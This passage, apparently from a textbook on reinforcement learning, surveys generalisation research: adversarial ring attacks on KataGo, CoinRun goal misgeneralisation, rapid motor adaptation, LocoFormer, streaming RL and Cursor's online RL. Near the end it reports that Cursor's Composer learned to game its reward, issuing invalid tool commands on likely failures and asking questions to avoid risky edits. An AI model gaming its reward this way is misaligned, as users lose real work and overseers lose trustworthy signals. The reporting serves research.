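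KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 per cent of the self-play games from ring positions. This worked against the original attacker, and one retrained network won all 50 games while searching only 32 positions per move. But further training of the attacker restored many of its wins, as the table shows. The last two rows come from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), which also reports an attack without rings. In this attack, KataGo is led to give away two stones, and the December 2023 network lost 91 per cent of games when searching 512 positions per move. The attack is much less effective when KataGo searches deeply.

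Tseng and colleagues then tried a more thorough defence. Over nine rounds they alternately trained KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the latest KataGo, with 18 per cent of the defender's games played against the attacker. Each defender beat nearly all the attackers it had trained against when it used at least a little search, but the defenders stayed vulnerable throughout when they used almost none. The ninth attacker still won 42 per cent of games against the final defender when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute, won 81 per cent at 512 positions but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Retraining easily closed off known attacks and increased the compute needed to find new ones, especially against deep search, but it did not remove the weakness. Nearly all the successful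 attacks were variations on the ring. To a person they look much alike and are equally easy to stop, but what the network learned from one did not reliably carry over to the next.

One possible cause was KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer. With deep search, it won two of three games against professionals. A ring attack adapted to this program still won 78 per cent of games when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. The researchers think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only itself always faces an equal opponent that judges positions the same way, so its mistakes are rarely exposed.

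## Randomly generated game levels: how much variety a policy needs, and which rule it learns

A program that generates game levels lets researchers control how varied the training data is. They have little control over this with chess networks, which mostly train on positions from ordinary games. The program builds each level from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. An experimenter can train an agent on a fixed set of levels, such as 500, and then test it on levels from other seeds. The same program makes both sets, so the new levels are no harder on average than the training levels. The generalisation gap, which is the difference in the agent's success between the two sets, then measures how much of that success depends on having trained on those particular levels.

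### From a hundred levels to an unlimited supply

Researchers used to test most game-playing agents on the levels they had trained them on. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a simple game called CoinRun so that they could train and test agents on different levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and the coin is the only reward. The researchers trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Another agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels and encountered about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, and its weights stayed fixed during testing.

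The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent got the coin. The small network has three convolutional layers, and the larger one is a deeper design called IMPALA.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
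| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks have a gap of about 33 points, and the larger one is no better on new levels. With 4,000, the larger network is more than 17 points ahead on new levels. The extra capacity helps only when the training set is varied enough. Similarly, larger chess networks overfitted on ten thousand games but not on a hundred thousand.

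Cobbe and colleagues also tried the standard remedies for overfitting with a training set of 500 levels. Penalising large weights, switching off random parts of the network during training, covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles, and normalising the activations within each batch all improved scores on new levels. Combining several of these added little, which suggests that they address much the same weakness. Making the agent act more randomly helped more than any of them, whether by replacing some of its actions with random ones or by rewarding it for keeping its choices uncertain. Those runs lasted twice as long as most of the others, so the comparison isn't quite even.

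The number of levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze game from the same study, the larger network still had a gap of 12 points at 16,000 levels and needed 64,000 to nearly close it. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the design to a collection of sixteen games called Procgen. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost all of them and needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap. In Procgen's version of CoinRun, a policy that receives blanked-out images still scores half the maximum, so 67 per cent on new levels is a weak result.

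Beyond a certain point, adding levels also raised the training score in many Procgen games. In supervised learning, the training score usually falls as examples are added, because a larger set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the mix of easy and hard levels, which works as a curriculum because skills learned on the easy levels help the agent through the hard ones.

In another experiment, agents played the same levels in the same order every time, moving on only when they had finished the current one. This resembles how researchers trained agents on Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

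### Why shortcuts stop paying

A policy-gradient update strengthens the link between the rewarded action and every image feature the network was responding to, whether or not the feature mattered. Suppose a striped crate happens to stand just before a pit. Reinforcing a jump there makes the network more likely to jump at both pits and striped crates. In another level, the same kind of crate stands under a saw, and jumping is fatal. The update from that level weakens the link from crates to jumping, while the link from pits to jumping keeps growing across levels. Opposing updates to the junction robot's shared weight cancelled in the same way.

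A rough calculation shows why a handful of levels is not enough. If an image had a million yes-or-no details irrelevant to whether to jump, and each matched the right choice in half of all levels, about a thousand would match in all of ten levels by chance. Over thirty levels, probably none would. A real network can combine details, so there are far more accidental rules it could learn, and it is not surprising that it needs thousands of levels.

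### Not knowing which level this is

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that a limited training set also changes the problem the agent faces. Even when the screen shows everything relevant, training on only a few levels doesn't determine what the screen implies in a new one, because several environments are consistent with that training. Like an agent in a maze that sees only what is straight ahead, the agent must act on incomplete information, though what it lacks is experience of more levels rather than a fuller view.

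Write D for the training data and M for an environment consistent with it. If the true environment comes from the assumed prior distribution, the expected return at test time is

J(π) = average of J_M(π) over environments M drawn from P(M|D)

Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent observes only part of the state, and "epistemic" refers to the limits of the agent's knowledge. Ordinary training optimises the policy for the training levels, and the resulting policy can perform poorly on this average.

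Suppose a robot must leave a building by one of two doors, and a sign shows which. Choosing the wrong door incurs a penalty of 1 and returns the robot to the same sign. The robot has learned every sign in the training buildings, so it incurs no penalty there by always taking the indicated door. In new buildings, it reads the sign correctly 90 per cent of the time. With 20 attempts, its options compare as follows.

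| Rule | Average wrong doors in a new building |
|---|---|
| Always take the door it believes is right | 2.0 |
| Choose either door with equal probability | 1.0 |
| Take the believed door 75 per cent of the time | 0.6 |
| Take the believed door, then switch if it was wrong | 0.1 |

Ghosh and colleagues prove that in guessing problems of this kind, the best policy without memory hedges, choosing each option with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio three to one, so the policy chooses the more likely option 75 per cent of the time. In the training buildings, this hedging would make the robot try an average of one wrong door every three runs, so training removes it. Training also gives the robot no reason to remember failed attempts, because it never fails.

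The best policy sometimes takes an action that isn't the best in any possible environment. Suppose two environments are equally likely. One button gains 1 in the first and loses 2 in the second, another loses 2 in the first and gains 1 in the second, and waiting gains nothing. Either button loses 0.5 on average, so a memoryless policy should always wait, even though an agent that knew which environment it was in would never wait.

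To test the idea, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a game in which an agent keeps guessing which item of clothing a picture shows until it is right. The standard agent repeated its first wrong guess until time ran out. Agents that guessed at random after a mistake, or worked through the labels by elimination, performed the same in training but did better on new images. The problem doesn't arise in ordinary classification, where there is only one guess and choosing the most probable label is optimal.

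The argument helps explain why randomness worked so well in CoinRun, but it also implies that an agent should hedge only where it is uncertain, rather than act equally randomly everywhere. Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, comes closer to this. It trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy, which keeps any action that at least one of the four favours. With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 maze levels, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of the untrained, random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less, so some of the benefit comes from using several networks.

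### When the coin moves

A small generalisation gap shows that an agent can handle new levels from the same generator, but not which rule it has learned. In CoinRun, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" produce the same behaviour in every level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over and only its goal is wrong. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck.

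The raw success rate can overstate how much an agent seeks the coin, because coins often lie on the way to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study that shares the game's name, trained an agent on the same number of levels and found that it got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A crude program that only moved rightwards, jumping at random, got it in 55.50 per cent. The 3.63-point difference may come from the trained agent's ability to avoid monsters and lava, so the agent may have had hardly any tendency to seek the coin.

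Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the fault by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, or about 2,000 levels. Increasing the share helped further. In the other 98 per cent, both rules earned the same reward, however much the platforms and enemies varied. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and their agent then sought coins wherever they were placed.

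The variation needed isn't always so small. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the top right corner, and the agent still went to that corner when they moved the cheese elsewhere. They then trained with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, although by then location was an unreliable guide even in training.

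An agent can also learn the wrong rule when nothing stays in a fixed place. In one game, only opening chests earned a reward and keys were scarce during training. The agent learned to gather keys. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

Even the two parts of a single agent can learn different rules. PPO trains a policy together with a second network, the critic, which estimates V(s). In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate still peaked at the wall, but in all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The policy had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall that the critic valued.

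### Preferences after one or two training stages

These experiments show that agents can learn the wrong rule, but they don't show how to predict which one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) systematically studied which rule agents learn, using eight-by-eight mazes. An agent sees an image of the maze, earns 1 for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and loses 0.1 for every other step. The goals combine three colours with four shapes. Twelve agents trained on one goal each for three million steps. Eight copies of each agent then trained for another three million steps, each copy on a different one of eight red or black goals. That makes 108 agents, or 298 including those trained with an unrewarded distractor object in the maze.

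Brown and Young then placed every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. The objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had ever had as a goal. There were 24 objects in total, giving 276 pairs, and each pair was tested for 100 episodes. Here, saying that an agent "prefers" an object means only that it reaches that object first more often.

Such choices were mostly consistent, although training did nothing to make them so. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent, fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict which object the agent preferred in the rest. Excluding near-ties, these predictions were correct in 89.73 per cent of cases.

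Some features affected later choices much more than others. Shape generally had more influence than colour. Crosses had the most influence and black the least, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. An agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite tendency in a maze agent trained on a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. The objects and networks were different, so the preference for shape over colour holds at best on average.

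Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the preference for that feature and added little preference for the new one. For example, training on a red cross after a red diamond mostly strengthened the preference for red, and the agent was much less attracted to crosses than one trained only on a red cross. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could therefore change the final preferences considerably, but order made little difference when the goals had nothing in common.

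### Latent policy gradients

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young replace the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, and simulate how training would change them. They call the method latent policy gradients. An object is a list φ with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. Its value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw

where S is a table of fitted constants, the same for all agents. It determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. In a maze with objects of values v₁ and v₂, the model gives the chances of reaching the first, the second or neither in the proportions e^v₁ : e^v₂ : 1.

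A training stage with one goal and no distractor becomes gradient ascent on

J = p + τ·h(p), with p = σ(v)

where p is the probability of reaching the goal and h(p) is its entropy, which is largest at even odds. The constant τ stops p from rising all the way to 1. Working out the gradient gives

∇J = (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

The ten numbers therefore move in the fixed direction Sᵀφ until the goal's value reaches 1/τ, and then stop. Each later stage starts where the previous one ended.

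The main findings also appear in a simplified case where every feature is equally salient, no feature affects any other, all values start at zero, and 1/τ is 2.

| Value of each feature | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After further training on a red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After training on a red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, the red cross already has a value of 1 because it is red. It needs only one more unit, which red and cross share equally. The cross therefore ends up with half the value it would otherwise have had, red gains value, and the diamond keeps its value because the second stage contains no diamonds. In a maze with a red diamond and a red cross, this model agent would go to the diamond 59 per cent of the time and to the cross, its most recent goal, 36 per cent.

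The matrix SSᵀ describes how training on one feature changes the value of another, much as the inner product of gradients described the effect of training for the junction robot. In the fitted version, about two-thirds of the gain from training on a red cross goes to the shape, compared with 44 per cent for a red diamond. This matches the difference in the two agents' behaviour.

The full model has 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with simpler versions. The loss in the table is the average KL(observed‖predicted) over the three outcomes, and accuracy is the share of pairs, excluding near-ties, for which the model correctly predicts the preferred object.

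| Model | Loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 87.7 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 87.1 |
| Same, with no effect of one feature on another | 0.177 | 84.2 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 77.3 |
| Equal odds for every outcome | 0.368 | – |

These figures come from the data used for fitting, but the loss was only slightly higher, at 0.153, on training histories left out of the fit. Constants fitted only to single-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents fairly well, with a loss of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for predicting equal odds. No model that adds separate values for colour and shape could achieve a loss below 0.125 on the full data. Accuracy falls to 79.0 per cent when measured only on which of the two objects the agent favoured, ignoring episodes that ended at neither.

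The second row of the table weakens the case for a detailed theory of training order. Knowing all the goals an agent has had improves accuracy a good deal, but also knowing their order adds only 0.6 points. Brown and Young accept that order effects explain little of the variation and that their model may not fully describe those effects. They tested only small maze agents, with one type of network, one algorithm, one kind of maze, at most two training stages and a single run per training history. The constants in S also come from observed preferences, so the method can't make predictions for a different network or set of objects without new experiments. Brown and Young hope to extend the method to language models, which go through many training stages.

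### Learning from a single setting

Variety is easy to add when a program generates the levels, but harder when each new setting means building another machine. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) study what an agent can learn from a single context when the designers know the equations that govern it. A context is a set of quantities, such as mass or friction, that stay constant during an episode. Jeen trained walking bodies under two settings of mass and damping, but Chapman and colleagues need only one context because they calculate what would have happened in similar ones.

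Each recorded step consists of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Context sample enhancement shifts the next state by its rate of change with respect to the context, multiplied by the size of the imagined change in context, and corrects the reward in the same way. Suppose the context is the mass of a cart, and a push adds 1 metre per second to the speed of a 1-kilogram cart. The gain in speed is inversely proportional to mass, so near 1 kilogram it falls by about 0.1 for every extra 0.1 kilogram. The method would therefore record a gain of 0.8 for a 1.2-kilogram cart, where the true figure is 0.83, and no gain for a 2-kilogram cart, where the true figure is 0.5.

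Chapman and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the resulting error in Q grows no faster than the square of the distance from the training context. They report that in simulated control tasks the method generalises about as well as training under many randomly chosen physical settings, which is the usual approach in robotics.

The conditions are demanding, since the agent must observe the context, the designers must be able to compute the rates of change, and the dynamics and rewards must vary smoothly. CoinRun level layouts don't meet the last condition, because moving a saw slightly can turn a safe jump into a fatal one. The proof also limits how much weight future rewards can have. If a small difference in the state carries over in full to the next step, and the policy's actions shift by as much as the state does, the discount factor has to be below 0.5, whereas the CoinRun agents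 trained with 0.999.

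## A walking robot and a code-completion model: two ways to follow a changing environment

No simulator perfectly matches a real robot on real ground, so roboticists who train a policy in simulation usually vary friction, load and motor strength at random, hoping that reality falls somewhere within the range. This practice is called domain randomisation. Once deployed, a policy can follow further changes either by keeping its weights fixed and taking input that shows what has changed, or by continuing to train. Researchers have tried both on walking robots, and the makers of a code editor have tried continued training with a very large number of users.

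Domain randomisation maximises the average return over physical settings e drawn from a chosen range:

J(π) = average of J_e(π) over settings e

On its own, this tends to produce a cautious policy. If nothing in the input shows which setting applies, the policy must use movements that work tolerably in all of them, much as Ghosh and colleagues' robot had to hedge between two doors.

Suppose the junction robot trains with its wires crossed in half of its runs, and each run has ten junctions. Without memory, it turns the right way at five junctions on average, whatever it does. If its input also includes its last command and the direction it then turned, the robot can get an average of 9.5 turns right, because the first turn is still a guess but reveals the wiring. It uses the same weights whether or not the wires are crossed.

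### Rapid Motor Adaptation

*RMA*, or Rapid Motor Adaptation (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), applies this idea to walking. It uses the A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot with three motors in each leg. The robot walks without vision and senses only its joint angles and speeds, its tilt, and which feet are touching the ground.

Training has two stages, both in simulation. In the first, the simulator supplies 17 numbers, e, that describe the current conditions: the mass and position of the load, the strength of each of the twelve motors, the friction and the local height of the ground. An encoder network μ compresses them into a code z of eight numbers. The base policy π receives this code along with the robot's state x and its previous action, and outputs a target angle for each joint:

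z = μ(e)

a_t = π(x_t, a_{t−1}, z)

PPO trains the two networks together, so the code comes to contain the information about the conditions that helps the robot walk. The robot earns reward for moving forward at up to 0.35 metres per second and loses it for wasted effort, jerky movement and hard footfalls. These penalties start small and grow during training, because the robot learns to stand still if they are at full strength from the start.

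A real robot has no access to e, so the second stage trains another network, the adaptation module φ, to estimate the code from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

ẑ_t = φ(x_{t−50}, a_{t−50}, …, x_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

φ can estimate the code because a joint never moves exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the load, the grip and the motor. In simulation the true code is known, so φ can learn it by supervised learning. During this stage the robot walks using φ's estimates, which are random at first. If it used the true code instead, the data would contain only good walking, and φ would have no training on the stumbles that its errors cause.

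On the real robot, both networks run with frozen weights. The base policy outputs an action 100 times a second, and the adaptation module updates the code about ten times a second. The first stage of training took 24 hours and the second took three, on a desktop computer with one graphics processor.

Kumar and colleagues first tested the system in simulation, under conditions slightly beyond the training range. Loads went up to 7 kilograms instead of 6, for example, and the conditions changed once every 100 steps on average instead of every 250.

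| Controller | Successful runs (%) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy with the true code | 76.2 | 1.35 |
| RMA | 73.5 | 1.34 |
| Domain randomisation alone | 62.4 | 1.13 |
| Estimating the 17 conditions themselves | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| Base policy without the adaptation module | 52.1 | 1.15 |
| Code tuned from trial runs | 41.7 | 0.95 |

RMA's success rate was within three percentage points of that of a controller given the true code, so estimating the code from movement reduced performance only slightly. But the controller with the true code still failed in nearly a quarter of runs, and better estimates could not have prevented those failures. Estimating all 17 conditions worked worse than ignoring them. Different combinations of conditions can affect movement in the same way, so half a second of walking doesn't provide enough information to distinguish them. The eight-number code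 avoids much of this problem because it only has to distinguish conditions that require different actions.

The real A1 walked on sand, mud and dirt and through tall vegetation without failing. It succeeded in 80 per cent of trials on piles of cement and pebbles and in 70 per cent on the steps of a hiking trail. Its training had included no stairs, sinking ground or plants. Indoors, it crossed a foam mattress every time and managed a 15-centimetre step down in 80 per cent of trials. Most of the indoor figures come from only five trials each.

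The manufacturer's controller failed on uneven foam and began to perform worse at a load of 8 kilograms. With the adaptation module switched off, the robot rarely fell under heavier loads but stopped moving forward. With the module on, the robot carried up to 12 kilograms, equal to its own weight, with a high success rate.

In another test, the robot, with plastic on its feet, crossed an oily plastic sheet and succeeded in 90 per cent of runs. In one recorded run, two of the eight numbers in the code shifted when the robot began to slip. The robot then roughly recovered its stepping rhythm, using slightly more force at the knee, and the code stayed at its new values while the ground was slippery.

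### A longer memory for unfamiliar bodies

Kumar and colleagues also tried a single network that received the movement history directly, with no separate code. It produced an unnatural gait and performed poorly in simulation. Four years later, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) made this kind of design work in *LocoFormer*, with far more varied training and a much longer memory.

The walking robot's policy is a single transformer, trained by PPO on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The network receives no description of the body it controls. With six layers and segments of 128 steps, its memory can reach back 896 steps, or about 18 seconds. The network keeps this memory after a fall. In training, each robot had several attempts in a row, and the objective was the total reward over all of them, so a clumsy first attempt could increase the total if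 it revealed how the body worked.

The simulated test used ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. A score of 1 means the robot reached a randomly placed goal. TRON1, in the last column, is a two-legged robot without ankle joints.

| Controller | Average of ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate controller trained on each robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LocoFormer after five seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
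| LocoFormer with no practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Transformer with a description of the body but a 64-step memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Older type of memory network (GRU), same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |

On TRON1, knowing the body's layout did not make up for lacking a long memory. The GRU had the same training as LocoFormer, so its result shows that varied training alone was not enough either.

Liu and colleagues then ran the controller on real robots and altered them. When they locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs within two to three seconds. After they cut off another robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began to move forward with large swings of its thighs. An unstable two-legged robot fell on its first attempt but walked steadily on its third. The training had included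 no three-legged robots and no such amputations. These were demonstrations without success rates, so they show that such recoveries can happen but not how often.

### What fixed weights can and can't do

Since the weights never change, this kind of adaptation can't overwrite a skill. When Liu and colleagues locked the wheels of a rolling robot, it switched to walking, then went back to rolling when they unlocked them. Such a robot can lose only information that is too old to still be in its memory, and it can usually regain that information by moving for a few more seconds.

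The drawback is that training must already have prepared a suitable response. Suppose the junction robot's brakes wear out, so that it overshoots each turn, and nothing similar happened in training. Its history shows the overshoot, but no update has linked such a history to braking earlier. Its response will depend on how updates for other histories happened to change the shared weights. Sometimes that response works well, as when the A1 carried 12 kilograms after training with at most 6 and LocoFormer coped with severed legs, but neither result was guaranteed.

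A frozen policy can fail even when a change in the environment appears directly in its input. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal somewhere in front of it, with the goal's coordinates included in the input. When they moved the area where goals appeared by 3 metres, the robot never reached one. Walking there needs no new physical skill, but the coordinates were outside the range that the network had learned to use.

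World models, which are learned models of the environment that a planner can use, rather than policies, have a similar weakness. Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained two kinds of world-model agent in one room of a simple simulated building in *Before We Adapt*, then measured their one-step prediction error in the other rooms without further training. The rules of movement were the same in every room. The error rose in unfamiliar rooms when the input was the agent's position and direction, especially far from the training coordinates. Predictions were much more stable when the input was the distance to nearby obstacles, and a mixture of the two inputs gave results in between.

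A step forward changes the position by the same amount in every room, but a network fitted to one range of coordinates doesn't automatically extend that rule to another range. Giving the network distances to walls instead of coordinates removes most of the problem, because similar numbers recur in every room. Mesbah and Wu regard this as an optimistic case, since they chose the distances to be insensitive to the change they were testing. They also measured prediction error rather than success at a task, so the study doesn't show how much worse a planner would act. The study is indirectly relevant to policy networks, because what a network can reuse without training depends partly on how its input describes the world.

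### Learning from every step

For changes that training did not prepare the policy for, the weights themselves have to change. Streaming reinforcement learning does this after every step, using only the latest experience and then discarding it. Most deep reinforcement learning instead collects a batch of experience before each update. In place of the advantage, the streaming method uses the temporal-difference error, in which γ is the discount factor:

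δ = r + γ · V(next state) − V(current state)

It is positive when a step turned out better than the critic network expected. A single step gives a very noisy estimate, and one large error can wreck a working policy. Vitchutripop and colleagues therefore tested an update rule called ObGD, which limits the step size α:

α ← min( α, 1 / (κ · max(|δ|, 1) · ‖u‖₁) )

θ ← θ + α · δ · u

Here u is a running sum of recent gradients in which older ones fade, so that a reward can also reinforce the actions that led up to it. The term ‖u‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in u, and κ is a constant. Multiplying out the two lines shows that the absolute weight changes in one update sum to at most 1/κ, however large the surprise. An update can still affect behaviour in situations other than the current one, so interference remains possible.

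The robot first learned to walk by ordinary batch training with PPO. It then trained for 500,000 steps in unchanged conditions, and for another 1.5 million after the researchers suddenly disabled one leg, moved the goals, or made the floor slippery. They give the new friction coefficient as −1.8, which is physically impossible, so it is unclear how slippery the floor was. They tested the policy every 10,000 steps. The table gives the best success rate in any test after the change, with the average over those tests in brackets. Adam is the most common update rule in deep learning, and layer normalisation rescales the network's activations to keep them in a steady range.

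| Method | Broken leg (%) | Moved goals (%) | Slippery floor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Batch PPO | 41.2 (11.1) | 6.0 (0.8) | 0.4 (0.0) |
| Streaming with Adam | 18.8 (8.0) | 10.8 (2.6) | 3.2 (0.3) |
| Streaming with ObGD | 93.6 (64.4) | 80.8 (30.6) | 42.0 (11.3) |
| Streaming with adaptive ObGD | 96.8 (74.7) | 65.6 (18.1) | 36.8 (9.7) |
| The same, with layer normalisation | 86.4 (53.8) | 84.8 (43.6) | 67.6 (27.8) |

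The best rates overstate the robot's typical performance, because each is the highest of 150 tests in a run. The averages better reflect how the robot would have performed over the whole period, including the time before it recovered. They are still far above the frozen policy's scores in most cases.

Updating at every step was not an advantage in itself. With Adam, streaming did worse than batch PPO on the broken leg and only slightly better on the other two changes. The large gains came with ObGD and its variants, so the comparison is better evidence about how to limit updates than about whether to use batches.

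Robot arms adapted less well. In a task where an arm pushed a cube to a target, the researchers moved the target by 15 centimetres. The variant with layer normalisation reached 78.4 per cent at its best, but all the streaming methods then fell to around 20 per cent, although the conditions hadn't changed again. A humanoid robot with impaired joints improved only from 8 to 24.8 per cent at best in a box-moving task. Long training under changing conditions can also make a network lose plasticity, as happened with a simulated ant on ground whose friction changed.

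The whole study took place in simulation, where falls cause no damage. At LocoFormer's rate of 50 decisions a second, 1.5 million steps would take a real robot more than eight hours.

Vitchutripop and colleagues measured adaptation and explicitly left forgetting out. After the robot had learned to walk with a broken leg, they did not restore the leg and test the old gait. One of their results suggests that keeping a network easy to change can also make it easier to damage. A variant that regularly resets little-used parts of the network was the first to recover meaningfully after the goals moved, but it had also lost the most skill before then, while conditions were unchanged.

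### A completion model that trains on its users

Code completion offers far more feedback than a robot can collect. Tab is the completion model in Cursor, a code editor that became Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, the model predicts the next edit, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept a suggestion. In *A new Tab model*, Kravtsov describes it as a custom language model that also predicts where in the code the programmer will want to go next.

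Cursor's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reports that the company's code-completion model was handling over 400 million requests a day, and that too many unwanted suggestions were distracting users. Cursor could have added a separate filter to hide suggestions that users were unlikely to accept. Instead, it used policy gradient to train the model itself to make fewer of them.

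In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. Any other threshold c works in the same way, with rewards of 1 − c and −c. The actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the suggestion's length and for jumps to other places in the code.

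Suppose p is 0.1 in some situation and the model shows a suggestion half the time. Showing a suggestion is worth −0.15 on average and showing nothing is worth 0, so the policy's average is −0.075. The advantage is then −0.075 for showing a suggestion and +0.075 for showing nothing. On average, updates make the model less likely to show suggestions in that situation and in others whose gradients point the same way.

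The policy gradient is an average over the current policy's own actions, so suggestions stored before an update give a biased estimate of the gradient after it. The stored data also lacks users' reactions to suggestions that only the new version would make. The company therefore needs on-policy data, which it gets by releasing each new version to users. Such data may also affect how much a language model forgets. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, long enough for 25 to 33 million requests at the average rate.

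The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of use, users accepted only about 1 per cent more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Withholding a fifth of its predecessor's suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, would have raised the acceptance rate nearly as much. The main benefit seems to have been fewer interruptions, which was the company's aim, rather than more useful completions.

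Jackson and colleagues don't report the acceptance rate itself, or whether accepted code was correct. They also don't test the model on a known change, such as a new version of a programming library, with and without continued training. The results therefore show that the method improved the model, but not how well the model follows a changing environment.

The account also contains no measure of how well the model kept its older abilities. The overall acceptance rate could hide a decline in a rare programming language, just as KataGo's overall win rate hid its weakness against rings.

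In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They report a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor deploys each version only if a set of standard tests shows no significant decline. The tests check for forgetting, at least of the skills they cover, but the published account gives no scores for separate skills. In a comparison on real users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

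Continued training also exposed faults in Composer's reward. At first, the company discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid tool command, so the model received no penalty for them and learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. Later, it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell until the company changed the reward. A frozen model may also have learned to exploit faults in its reward, but it doesn't learn new ways to do so after release.

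### Speed, range, cost and forgetting

The four systems do different jobs, so the table compares the conditions under which each one adapts rather than their scores.

| System | Speed | Range | Cost | Risk of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMA | Under a second | Conditions fairly close to those in simulation | About 27 hours of training on a desktop computer, before use | None, as the weights are fixed |
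| LocoFormer | Seconds, sometimes after falls | Unfamiliar bodies and some kinds of damage | About 500 times the computing of a controller for one robot, before use | None, as the weights are fixed |
| Streaming on robots | Many thousands of steps | Changes that training never covered, with uneven success | Trial and error after every change | Present, but not measured |
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours per update | Whatever affects users' choices | Constant traffic, frequent releases and some bad suggestions | Present, but not measured |

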